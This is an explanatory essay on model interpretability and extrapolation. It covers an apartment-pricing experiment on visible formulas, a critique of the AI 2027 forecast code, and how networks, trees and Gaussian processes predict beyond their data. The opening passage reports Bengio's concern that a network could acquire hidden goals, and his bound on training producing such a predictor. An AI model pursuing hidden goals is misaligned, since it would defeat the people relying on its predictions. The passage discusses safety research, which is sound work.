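Suppose a doctor asks about the risk to asthma patients in ordinary care, and the Explainer generates the statement that intensive care accounts for their low death rate. If the network gives this statement a probability of 90%, and estimates a 16% risk of death if it is true and 8% if it is false, the answer is 15.2%. The doctor can read the statement and object to the 90%. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the statement is used to compute the answer. It resembles the text in Christiano's method, except that the network, rather than a person, estimates how plausible it is.

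Bengio's main concern is that a network could acquire hidden goals. Training therefore never rewards this one for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group the networks that random starting weights could produce according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in 10,000. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but the bound gives little assurance until someone can estimate them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that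 rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and mentions proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

The bound covers only harm that would take many coordinated errors, not unintended mistakes. The network is meant to reach the best conclusion from its prior and its data, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this conclusion may be wrong. If the records and medical papers were misleading, the network could assign 90% probability to the wrong explanation for asthma without having any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but they have no finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that the network's weights could contain information it cannot express in words, which a doctor reading its statements would never see.

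## Whether people find errors in assumptions they can see

A readable model protects people from a wrong assumption only if someone reads the assumption and recognises that it is wrong. Caruana's colleagues recognised the error about asthma, but they were researchers examining a model before anyone used it. Most doctors, judges and loan officers use a model while they are busy with a case.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

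Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a model. In its shortest form, the model was

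$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Two groups had a model that used two facts about each apartment, two had a model that used eight, and the fifth had no model. For each model, one group saw the formula and the other saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model, or from chance.

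Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the first ten of these 12, which were ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
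|---|---|---|---|
| Formula shown, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula shown, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Formula hidden, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Formula hidden, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short visible formula was by far the easiest for people to predict, so it had what Lipton calls simulatability. The long visible formula was the hardest, even harder than a hidden one. It may also have looked wrong in places. It gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily take that for a mistake.

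Being able to predict the model did not improve people's own estimates. The errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. Having any model reduced the error by roughly $95,000, and all four groups would have done even better by copying the model's prediction. In this experiment, people with the short visible formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the long hidden one, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

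The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, though few buyers would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003).

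The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the short formula gives $1,190,000. Participants who saw a formula made larger errors in estimating the apartment's price than participants whose formula was hidden, and people with no model made the smallest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected a visible formula to help people catch such mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same.

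### Why seeing the formula did not help

The researchers suggested two reasons. A screen full of weights and sums may draw attention away from the apartment, so people overlook the third bathroom. People may also anchor on a number they have just written down. People who could see the short formula guessed the model's high prediction fairly accurately, and this guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who could not see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction.

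In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $1 million, sees $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million has moved 60% of the way. Group averages ranged from 55% to 64%, with no significant difference between the short visible formula and the long hidden one. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did. They had already looked at each apartment on its own, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate.

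The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives participants' average estimates for two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
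| Formula shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, the visible formula again kept people closer to the bad prediction, by about $110,000 per apartment. This is a moderate effect, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and many individuals would not have shown it. It appeared even though nobody had written down a guess to anchor on, so distraction is the more likely cause. With the warning, the remaining differences between visible and hidden formulas were small enough to be due to chance.

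Even the people who saw the warning may have trusted the model too much. They valued an invented apartment at $840,000 or more, although a much larger one in the same data, with one bedroom, one bathroom and 532 square feet, sold for $525,000. The size of their error is unknown because the invented apartment has no sale price. The experiment measured how far people moved away from a prediction that was clearly too high.

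The warning was about the apartment, and it helped people whether or not they could see the formula. A computer could issue such warnings for a black box as easily as for a points score ("Noticing that a model in use has started to fail"). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and showing the formula only on request. A hospital could do the same with a pneumonia score.

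People who read a model can also learn its mistakes. In a small pilot study, participants first estimated each apartment's price and then saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the short formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction. They had apparently learned how much the formula adds for a bathroom and begun to apply it themselves. This helps when the formula is right, but a doctor who memorizes a score could also make its errors.

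The experiments don't show that people are unable to find a bad assumption, because nobody asked the participants to criticise the formula. Their task was to estimate a price, and they received a flat payment of at most $2.50 for the whole session. The researchers, who were looking for weaknesses, found the bathroom problem by reading the weights and used it to choose the odd apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to see the formula therefore helped the researchers check it, although it was slightly harmful to the participants using it.

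Rudin's proposals involve both checking a model and using it. A lawyer who challenges a client's parole score is checking it and has a strong reason to, while a judge who handles dozens of cases a day is mostly using it. Caruana's approach relies on people checking the model before it is used.

Experts might do better than the participants, who were members of the public working with one kind of model. A doctor knows far more about asthma than most people know about bathrooms in Manhattan apartments. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists overtrusted and misused two tools for understanding models. One of the tools fits additive models of the kind that Caruana recommends.

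### A forecast with public code

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. To show that the date was plausible, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote a structured model to predict when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. They published the model's code.

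The model relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and publishes its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Its 50% horizon is longer because that threshold allows more failures. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

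Lifland and Jurkovic both started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, then each chose the horizon that would indicate a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model extends the horizon into the future until it reaches the chosen length. Each gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doubling, and about the same to a curve on which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The write-up described this second curve in words, without an equation.

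### The curve behind the words

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked out the equation and published it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less than the one before. The first n doublings then take

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

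Solving for n gives the number of doublings after a time t:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The horizon starts at H₀ and doubles n times, so H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, which is the same as

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. Lifland and Jurkovic's central values were 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for α. With these values, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. The sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never exceeds 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, ten times the length of the first. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

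| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | about 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The starting value H₀ does not affect the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user reduced H₀ from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. This test needs no algebra and would work just as well on a black box that let people change its inputs. With the equation, people can also see why this happens and that every positive starting value leads to the same problem.

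The equation also shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. Under steady doubling, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73. On the other curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the other curve this difference changes the date by only eight months.

titotal accepts that a curve with an infinite point can be a fair approximation over a short period, and the simulation does stop once the horizon reaches the threshold. But then the curve needs some support. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that a person who can do a one-month task needs little extra skill to do a two-month task, whereas the step from one day to two is larger. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short exercises.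 Late in the curve, the horizon also rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is too little time for a company to gain much new data or computing power.

METR's data cannot settle the argument. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 measurements then available. One was the curve above, for which α came out at about 8%. The other also sped up, but more gently. The two fit the measurements about equally well, but by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The health office with 1,600 cases had the same difficulty choosing between its epidemic curves.

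### Other faults in the model

The critique goes through the code and the write-up part by part. Apart from the curve, its main findings were these:

- The simulation varied most of its parameters at random to represent uncertainty, but it fixed α at 10%. With α at 5%, the curve becomes infinite after 90 months, and with α at 15%, after 30.
- Both curves also included a speed-up from AI systems helping with AI research, so the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than an exponential.
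- The formula for that speed-up gives implausible results for the past. It implies a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022, compared with 1.1 in 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress only 3–30% faster.
- A second version of the model, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, started from scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores, but the simulation never used it. It used dates that the two forecasters had entered themselves.
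- A graph that members of the group had shared widely did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, and it left out METR's two earliest measurements.
- One argument for accelerating progress pointed the other way. Companies now release their systems sooner after training them, which makes progress between release dates look faster than it really was.

Some of these are errors of reasoning, and others are mismatches between the write-up and the code. A reader could find the mismatches only by comparing the two. An auditor of a hospital score would have to do the same, because a clear description of a model doesn't show that the software matches it.

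The critic made a mistake too. titotal wrote that the description of the model left out the forecasters' own dates for RE-Bench, then found them in a table and apologised.

### What the forecasters replied

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered within days. They agreed that the shared graph misrepresented the model, withdrew the argument about release dates, and promised to explain more clearly what the "exponential" case contained and where the RE-Bench dates came from. They also paid titotal $500 under a program that rewards people for finding errors.

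They did not accept the main conclusions. They thought it right to model influences for which little data exists, and to adjust a fitted value by judgement when they knew something the data did not show. For example, when titotal let a program choose the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve, the result was about 0.5, close to the scores AI systems already had. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. They were right to reject it, but the forecast needed scores to reach 1.5, and a reference solution that scores 1.0 does not show that this is possible.

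They also defended the accelerating curve, arguing that a 1,000-year task will probably be only a little harder for a system that can already do a 100-year task. They admitted that their exact choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found it more plausible than the gentler one in the critique.

titotal had objected to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a fuller answer from later in the year, replies that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that modelling combined with vibes is better than vibes alone. It compares the scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course.

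A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained instead that so many of the model's parameters lacked firm data that its authors could have chosen values to match what they already believed. In that case, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand, and the equations would make their intuition look more authoritative without adding evidence. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He added that building the model had changed his own views and was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his expected date to 2028.

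Both points seem fair. Writing the opinions down as parameters let critics find α and ask why it was 10%. But most visitors to the website saw only the graphs, and titotal thought a casual reader would assume the graphs came from solid data or a strong theory. A readable model can therefore mislead people who don't read it, partly because they trust it more knowing that they could.

By the time of the critique, Lifland had written a new version that treated α as uncertain. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and a probability of about 25–40% that one would exist by the end of 2027. In December 2025, the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has since published a simplified version of that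 model, which outsiders can do only if they can see how the model works.

### The curves against later measurements

Later measurements might be expected to show which curve was better. METR's highest published 80% horizon in February 2026 was 1 hour and 3 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting ten months from April 2025, steady doubling predicts 70 minutes and the accelerating curve 78 minutes. The measured value is a little below both, and the gap between the curves is only eight minutes. (Neither figure includes the model's speed-up from AI research, which would raise them.)

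The measurements are too uncertain to resolve a gap of that size. In January 2026, METR switched to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new set includes more long tasks and leaves out some flawed old ones. The 80% horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was about one minute on the old set and is 34 seconds on the new one. The starting value of 15 minutes came from the old set and the 63 minutes from the new one, so part of the apparent growth, or lack of it, may come from the change of tasks. METR also corrected its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

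The result also depends on the success rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from roughly three times a year before 2024. Doubling every 4.5 months would be about 6.3 times a year. Someone who looks at the tenfold rate could conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, but the 80% horizon they used has grown more slowly than either of their curves.

The curves predict 10 hours and 38 hours for April 2027, so they should be easy to tell apart by then. But METR may not have enough long tasks to do so. According to its progress report, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the new set contains relatively few tasks that the latest systems fail, and METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, which would include one near 38 hours.

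The critique weakened the reasons for believing the forecast but did not show that it was wrong. A badly justified curve can still give roughly the right date, and 2027 has not arrived. Lifland's corrected model still gave a sizeable probability to the original date. Someone who had relied on the model should have become less certain after reading the critique, but not necessarily expected slower progress. titotal illustrated this with six curves that all fit METR's data if the reader accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of it. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

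### What it took to find the errors

The code was public and only about 300 lines long, so one person could read all of it. titotal was an unusually qualified reader who works with computer models professionally and spent much spare time on the project. titotal wrote the critique because the forecast kept spreading and seemed poorly supported. The authors answered questions and checked a draft for factual errors. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised both sides and remarked that the way to get such a thorough critique is to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen.

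Other readers who could have found the faults missed some or all of them. The group said that hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text before publication, although some saw only parts of it. *AI 2027* had been public for about two months when the critique appeared. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another person's attempt to examine the same code. This reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange the curve was and many of the other problems described in the critique.

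The case may also make public code look more effective than it usually is, because people hear about a readable model's errors only when someone finds them. Few models have a million visitors, a determined critic and authors who pay for corrections. A pneumonia score used by a single hospital might be just as short and public, but nobody outside the hospital would have much reason to spend weeks checking it. Unless the hospital pays someone to do so, the score's only readers may be doctors who are treating patients and have little time to look for errors.

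## How each kind of model behaves beyond its data

It takes little time to learn how a type of model usually behaves beyond its data. Suppose the data follow y = x² exactly at the whole numbers from x = 0 to x = 10, and several models predict y at x = 20. All of them can fit the data closely, but their predictions range from 35 to 400.

### Four predictions for x = 20

Suppose an analyst fits the equation y = ax² to the data and gets a = 1. Her model then predicts y = 400 at x = 20. A written equation applies to every x unless its author adds a limit.

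A decision tree divides the data at thresholds and predicts the average outcome in each group. If the last threshold is 9.5, every larger x falls into the group that contains only x = 10, so the tree predicts 100 at both x = 20 and x = 2,000. A random forest's predictions also stay constant far beyond the data, because those of all its trees do. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, point out that this can be desirable, because the predictions never leave the range of outcomes in the data. CURB-65 also levels off, although people wrote it. Blood urea values of 8 and 80 both add one point.

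Outside its training data, a ReLU network, the simple and common kind in Xu's theorem, continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data. For example, if a network learns x² from data that ends at x = 10, where the slope is 20, it predicts about 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 at x = 20.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior over whole curves. The analyst chooses a mean, a standard deviation and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With the most common kernel, the correlation between the values at x and x′ is

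$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ is called the length scale. If ℓ is 2, the correlation between x = 10 and x = 20 is about 4 in a million. The data then have almost no influence at x = 20, and the prediction returns to the prior mean. The stated uncertainty grows on the way, but only up to the prior's own standard deviation. An analyst who sets the prior from the data would use a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 33, which gives a 95% range of about −30 to 100. A value of 400 would lie 11 standard deviations above the mean. A longer length scale would delay the return to the mean.

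| Model | Prediction at x = 20 | Error if y = x² continues | Error if y stays at 100 after x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written equation | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| ReLU network | about 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Decision tree | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Gaussian process | 35 | 365 | 65 |

If the true curve levels off at x = 10, the tree is exactly right and the written equation has the largest error. The health office's exponential forecast could fail in the same way. A model's structure helps only when it is correct, and the 11 data points can't settle that here because they are the same whether the curve levels off or keeps following the equation. The correct prediction is weak evidence that the tree is a good model, since it would have predicted 100 whatever the curve did next.

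### Why a ReLU network continues in a straight line

Each unit in a ReLU network computes max(0, wx + b). For example, a unit with w = 1 and b = −4 gives zero up to x = 4 and then rises in a straight line. The network's output is a weighted sum of such units, so it consists of straight pieces joined at the points where units switch on or off. The output must be a straight line beyond the last switch, but this doesn't determine where the last switch occurs, so there could still be bends at x = 15 or x = 150.

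The theorem of Xu and colleagues describes how quickly the bends die out. Take any direction v from the origin, a distance t along it, and a further step h. The network's output f then satisfies

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t, so going ten times as far reduces the bound on it to a tenth.

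The theorem assumes a network with two layers, which training fits by reducing the squared error. It also assumes infinitely many units, random starting weights of a set size, and infinitely small training steps. Under these conditions, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, mathematicians can work out which function training will produce. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training gives the network the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that fit the data in a fixed set of features. Each feature switches on or off with one unit.
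2. Far from the origin, the direction v almost entirely determines whether a unit is on, because b is small compared with the distance.
3. The share of units that switch during a step from t to t + h is roughly proportional to h/(t(t + h)). Nearly a hundred times fewer units switch between 200 and 201 than between 20 and 21.
4. A unit's output grows only in proportion to t, so the few that switch matter less and less. The rest add the same amount at every step, which makes a straight line.

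In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the data. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to deeper ReLU networks.

The claim that β_v equals the slope at the edge of the data comes from experiments, not from the theorem. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) fitted networks to a wave, a line and a quadratic, and found that standard networks typically continued the local trend. The figure of 300 is therefore approximate. If the network's last straight piece joined the points at x = 9 and x = 10, its slope would be 19 and it would predict 290.

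Ziomek and colleagues also use the known result that an infinitely wide network, averaged over its random starting weights, predicts the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the network's architecture. So the difference between 300 and 35 comes from different kernels, which act as priors.

Even when the true relationship is a straight line, a ReLU network is guaranteed to learn it only if the training data extend in every direction. A network trained on y = 2x for positive x alone has no guarantee of being right at x = −5, whereas the equation y = ax, fitted to the same data, would be right there. Xu and colleagues compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Camels on grass, like Barnes's huskies on grass, are a combination missing from the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a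 similar pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training separated the digits it included into clear groups, but the digits from 5 to 9, which it did not include, stayed mixed together.

### Networks with other shapes

Engineers can replace the ReLU with another function, such as a sigmoid or tanh, that levels off at both ends. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks made of these units approach a constant exponentially fast outside the data. Unlike a tree's constant, this one can differ from the last value in the data. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3. The data reached only 9, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

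Many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Rocha and colleagues fitted 15 GELU networks to x², and 14 of them kept growing on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other. A symmetric curve normally requires some units that rise to the left and some that rise to the right, so each side has units that never level off. The growth is only linear, though, and at x = 200 one network gave about 1,100, while x² is 40,000.

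Adding a layer norm, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard mean and spread, has a larger effect. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network, a single layer norm anywhere keeps the average output within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. With no layer norm, training on some data sets leads to outputs that grow without limit. Their example is a network that sets the voltages in a robot arm from camera images and is given images with brighter pixels than any in its training data. A limit on the voltage could prevent an accident, but the output can still be wrong. Their networks with a layer norm also levelled off on the quadratic, so they avoided huge errors but did not follow the curve.

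A network can also have the right shape built in. Wu and colleagues proved that networks that multiply the outputs of their units extrapolate as polynomials. Under idealised conditions, one that multiplies two layers recovers a quadratic exactly if the training data include points on both sides of zero for every input. The example's data have no negative x, so this guarantee wouldn't cover them. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic well with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

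A network built from periodic functions can still fail to extend a repeating pattern beyond its data. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) tested networks of "snake" units, which compute x + sin²(ax) and learn the frequency a. These networks consistently failed to continue repeating signals, and training often raised the frequency until the waves could fit almost any set of points. They also trained a single snake unit on data generated by another snake unit with a frequency of 1. A perfect solution existed, but only a small minority of runs found it. An analyst who knows that a pattern repeats every year can write that period into an equation instead of having a model learn it from the data.

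Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its data only when its form matches the process that produced the data. They support this with the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly, and the network extrapolates with almost no error if the corner lies within the data. The conclusion is too strong if it means that every other model will be inaccurate. As they acknowledge, a network whose output levels off will make small errors where the true curve also levels off, even if the network has learned nothing about that region.

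Rocha and colleagues also limit their account of runaway predictions to networks with unbounded outputs and no layer norm or similar step. They discuss results from Kang and others, who found that when networks take complicated inputs such as images, their predictions tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best single guess for the training data, which would be 35 in the x² example. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous than runaway predictions in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurdly large one.

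### Near-certainty far from the data

A network that classifies cases usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

$$P(\text{class } k) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

where f_k is the score for class k. In a ReLU network, every score eventually becomes a straight line as the input moves away from the origin. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing. Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance. The probability of the leading class is then 73% at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction.

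Some written models have the same weakness. In logistic regression, the log-odds also follow a straight line, however far an input is from the data. Suppose a pneumonia model adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death for each heartbeat per minute, and a nurse types 800 instead of 80. The mistake multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.8 million. A tree or a points score would treat 800 like any other high heart rate.

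The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues still found highly confident predictions on images of noise, and reduced them by training networks to be unsure about such images. They also proved that networks based on distance from stored examples give every class nearly the same probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar result by adding an extra class that dominates the others far from the data. These changes affect how sure the network is, and a separate check could also flag the input as unfamiliar ("Noticing that a model in use has started to fail").

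### Equal fits that disagree outside the data

D'Amour and colleagues called a training method underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Their eye-pressure scores and epidemic fits were examples. The x² data allow a more extreme one. Consider the curves

$$y = x^2 + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-10)$$

The added product is zero at every whole number from 0 to 10, so any value of c fits the data perfectly. With c at either 10⁻¹⁰ or −10⁻¹⁰, the curve stays within 0.0001 of x² everywhere between 0 and 10. At x = 20, however, the curve is at about 1,070 for the positive value of c and about −270 for the negative one. A held-out test on points between 0 and 10 would need extremely precise measurements to tell these curves apart.

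The analyst chooses from this Rashomon set by writing y = ax². For a network, the choice depends on details such as the number of layers and the random starting weights.

Shen and Meinshausen used measurements of two air pollutants to show how much those details can matter. They trained networks to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons, using only the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon levels. The networks had three to nine layers, and each design was trained ten times from different starting weights. All fitted the training data well, but above that range their predictions scattered across the whole plot, and the deeper networks scattered more widely. This is only one data set, chosen to introduce a competing method. Still, the networks had the same data and differed only in depth and starting weights, which no doctor or engineer would think of as assumptions about pollution.

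Some later work narrows the scatter by changing the network's design. For instance, adding a layer norm keeps predictions from growing without limit, but only when the network is trained in the usual way. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a network with a layer norm can have other weights that fit the data just as well but let its outputs grow without limit. Their guarantee of bounded predictions holds because training from random starting weights doesn't lead to those weights. An auditor would therefore have to examine the network's training as well as its design.

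### What would justify a prediction

Statisticians have tried to state what someone must assume before a prediction at x = 20 is justified at all. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, divide the assumptions that researchers use into three kinds:

- a formula that holds everywhere, such as y = ax²
- a general property that carries over from the data, such as always rising or repeating every year
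- a known mechanism, such as a law of physics

Many methods rely on an unstated assumption about a general property of the curve. A decision tree, for example, treats the curve as flat outside the data.

Their own proposal is of the second kind. They assume that some feature of the curve, such as its slope, is never more extreme outside the data than inside. In the example, the slope runs from 0 to 20 within the data. If it stays in that range, y at x = 20 must lie between 100 and 300. They can apply the same idea to the rate at which the slope changes, which is 2 throughout the data. If that rate remains 2, y at x = 20 must be 400. The table also includes two weaker assumptions that Shen and Meinshausen analyse.

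| Assumption about the curve beyond x = 10 | Possible values at x = 20 |
|---|---|
| It never falls | 100 or more |
| Its slope is never steeper than 20, up or down | −100 to 300 |
| Its slope stays between 0 and 20 | 100 to 300 |
| Its slope keeps increasing at a rate of 2 | 400 only |

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but a narrow range can still miss the true value. If y = x² continues, the slope reaches 40 at x = 20, so the range from 100 to 300 is wrong. If the curve levels off, the assumption that gives exactly 400 is wrong. Both assumptions are true within the data, so testing them there can't show which one holds beyond it. Pfister and Bühlmann describe their condition as the assumption that "nothing unexpected happens" to the slope, or to its rate of change, outside the data.

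The advantage is that a reader can see the assumption and its consequences. The range also widens with distance, from 100–140 at x = 12 to 100–900 at x = 50, while the Gaussian process would keep giving −30 to 100. If someone needs a single number, the middle of the range has the smallest worst-case error, as Pfister and Bühlmann prove. At x = 20 the middle is 200, which is off by at most 100 if the slope stays between 0 and 20.

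Shen and Meinshausen look for extra information in the noise. Most statistical models add noise to the outcome:

$$Y = g(X) + \eta$$

Here g is the curve and η is the noise. As *Progression* (2024) explains, the outcomes at a given x then contain information only about the curve at that x. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider noise that enters before the curve does its work:

$$Y = g(X + \eta)$$

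Suppose X is the dose a doctor prescribes and X + η is the dose the patient actually takes. If g squares the dose taken and the largest prescription is 10, some patients will take 12 and have an outcome of 144. The data then cover the curve up to 12, although nobody was prescribed more than 10. If the noise were instead added to the outcome, 144 would only be the expected outcome of 100 for a prescription of 10, plus an error of 44.

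If the curve always rises and the noise has no upper or lower limit, the full spread of outcomes in the data provably determines the predictions everywhere. A model that fits only the average outcome doesn't use this information, so engression trains a network to predict the whole distribution with a proper scoring rule. On the air-pollution data, engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range before it began to drift, and its results varied much less between network designs.

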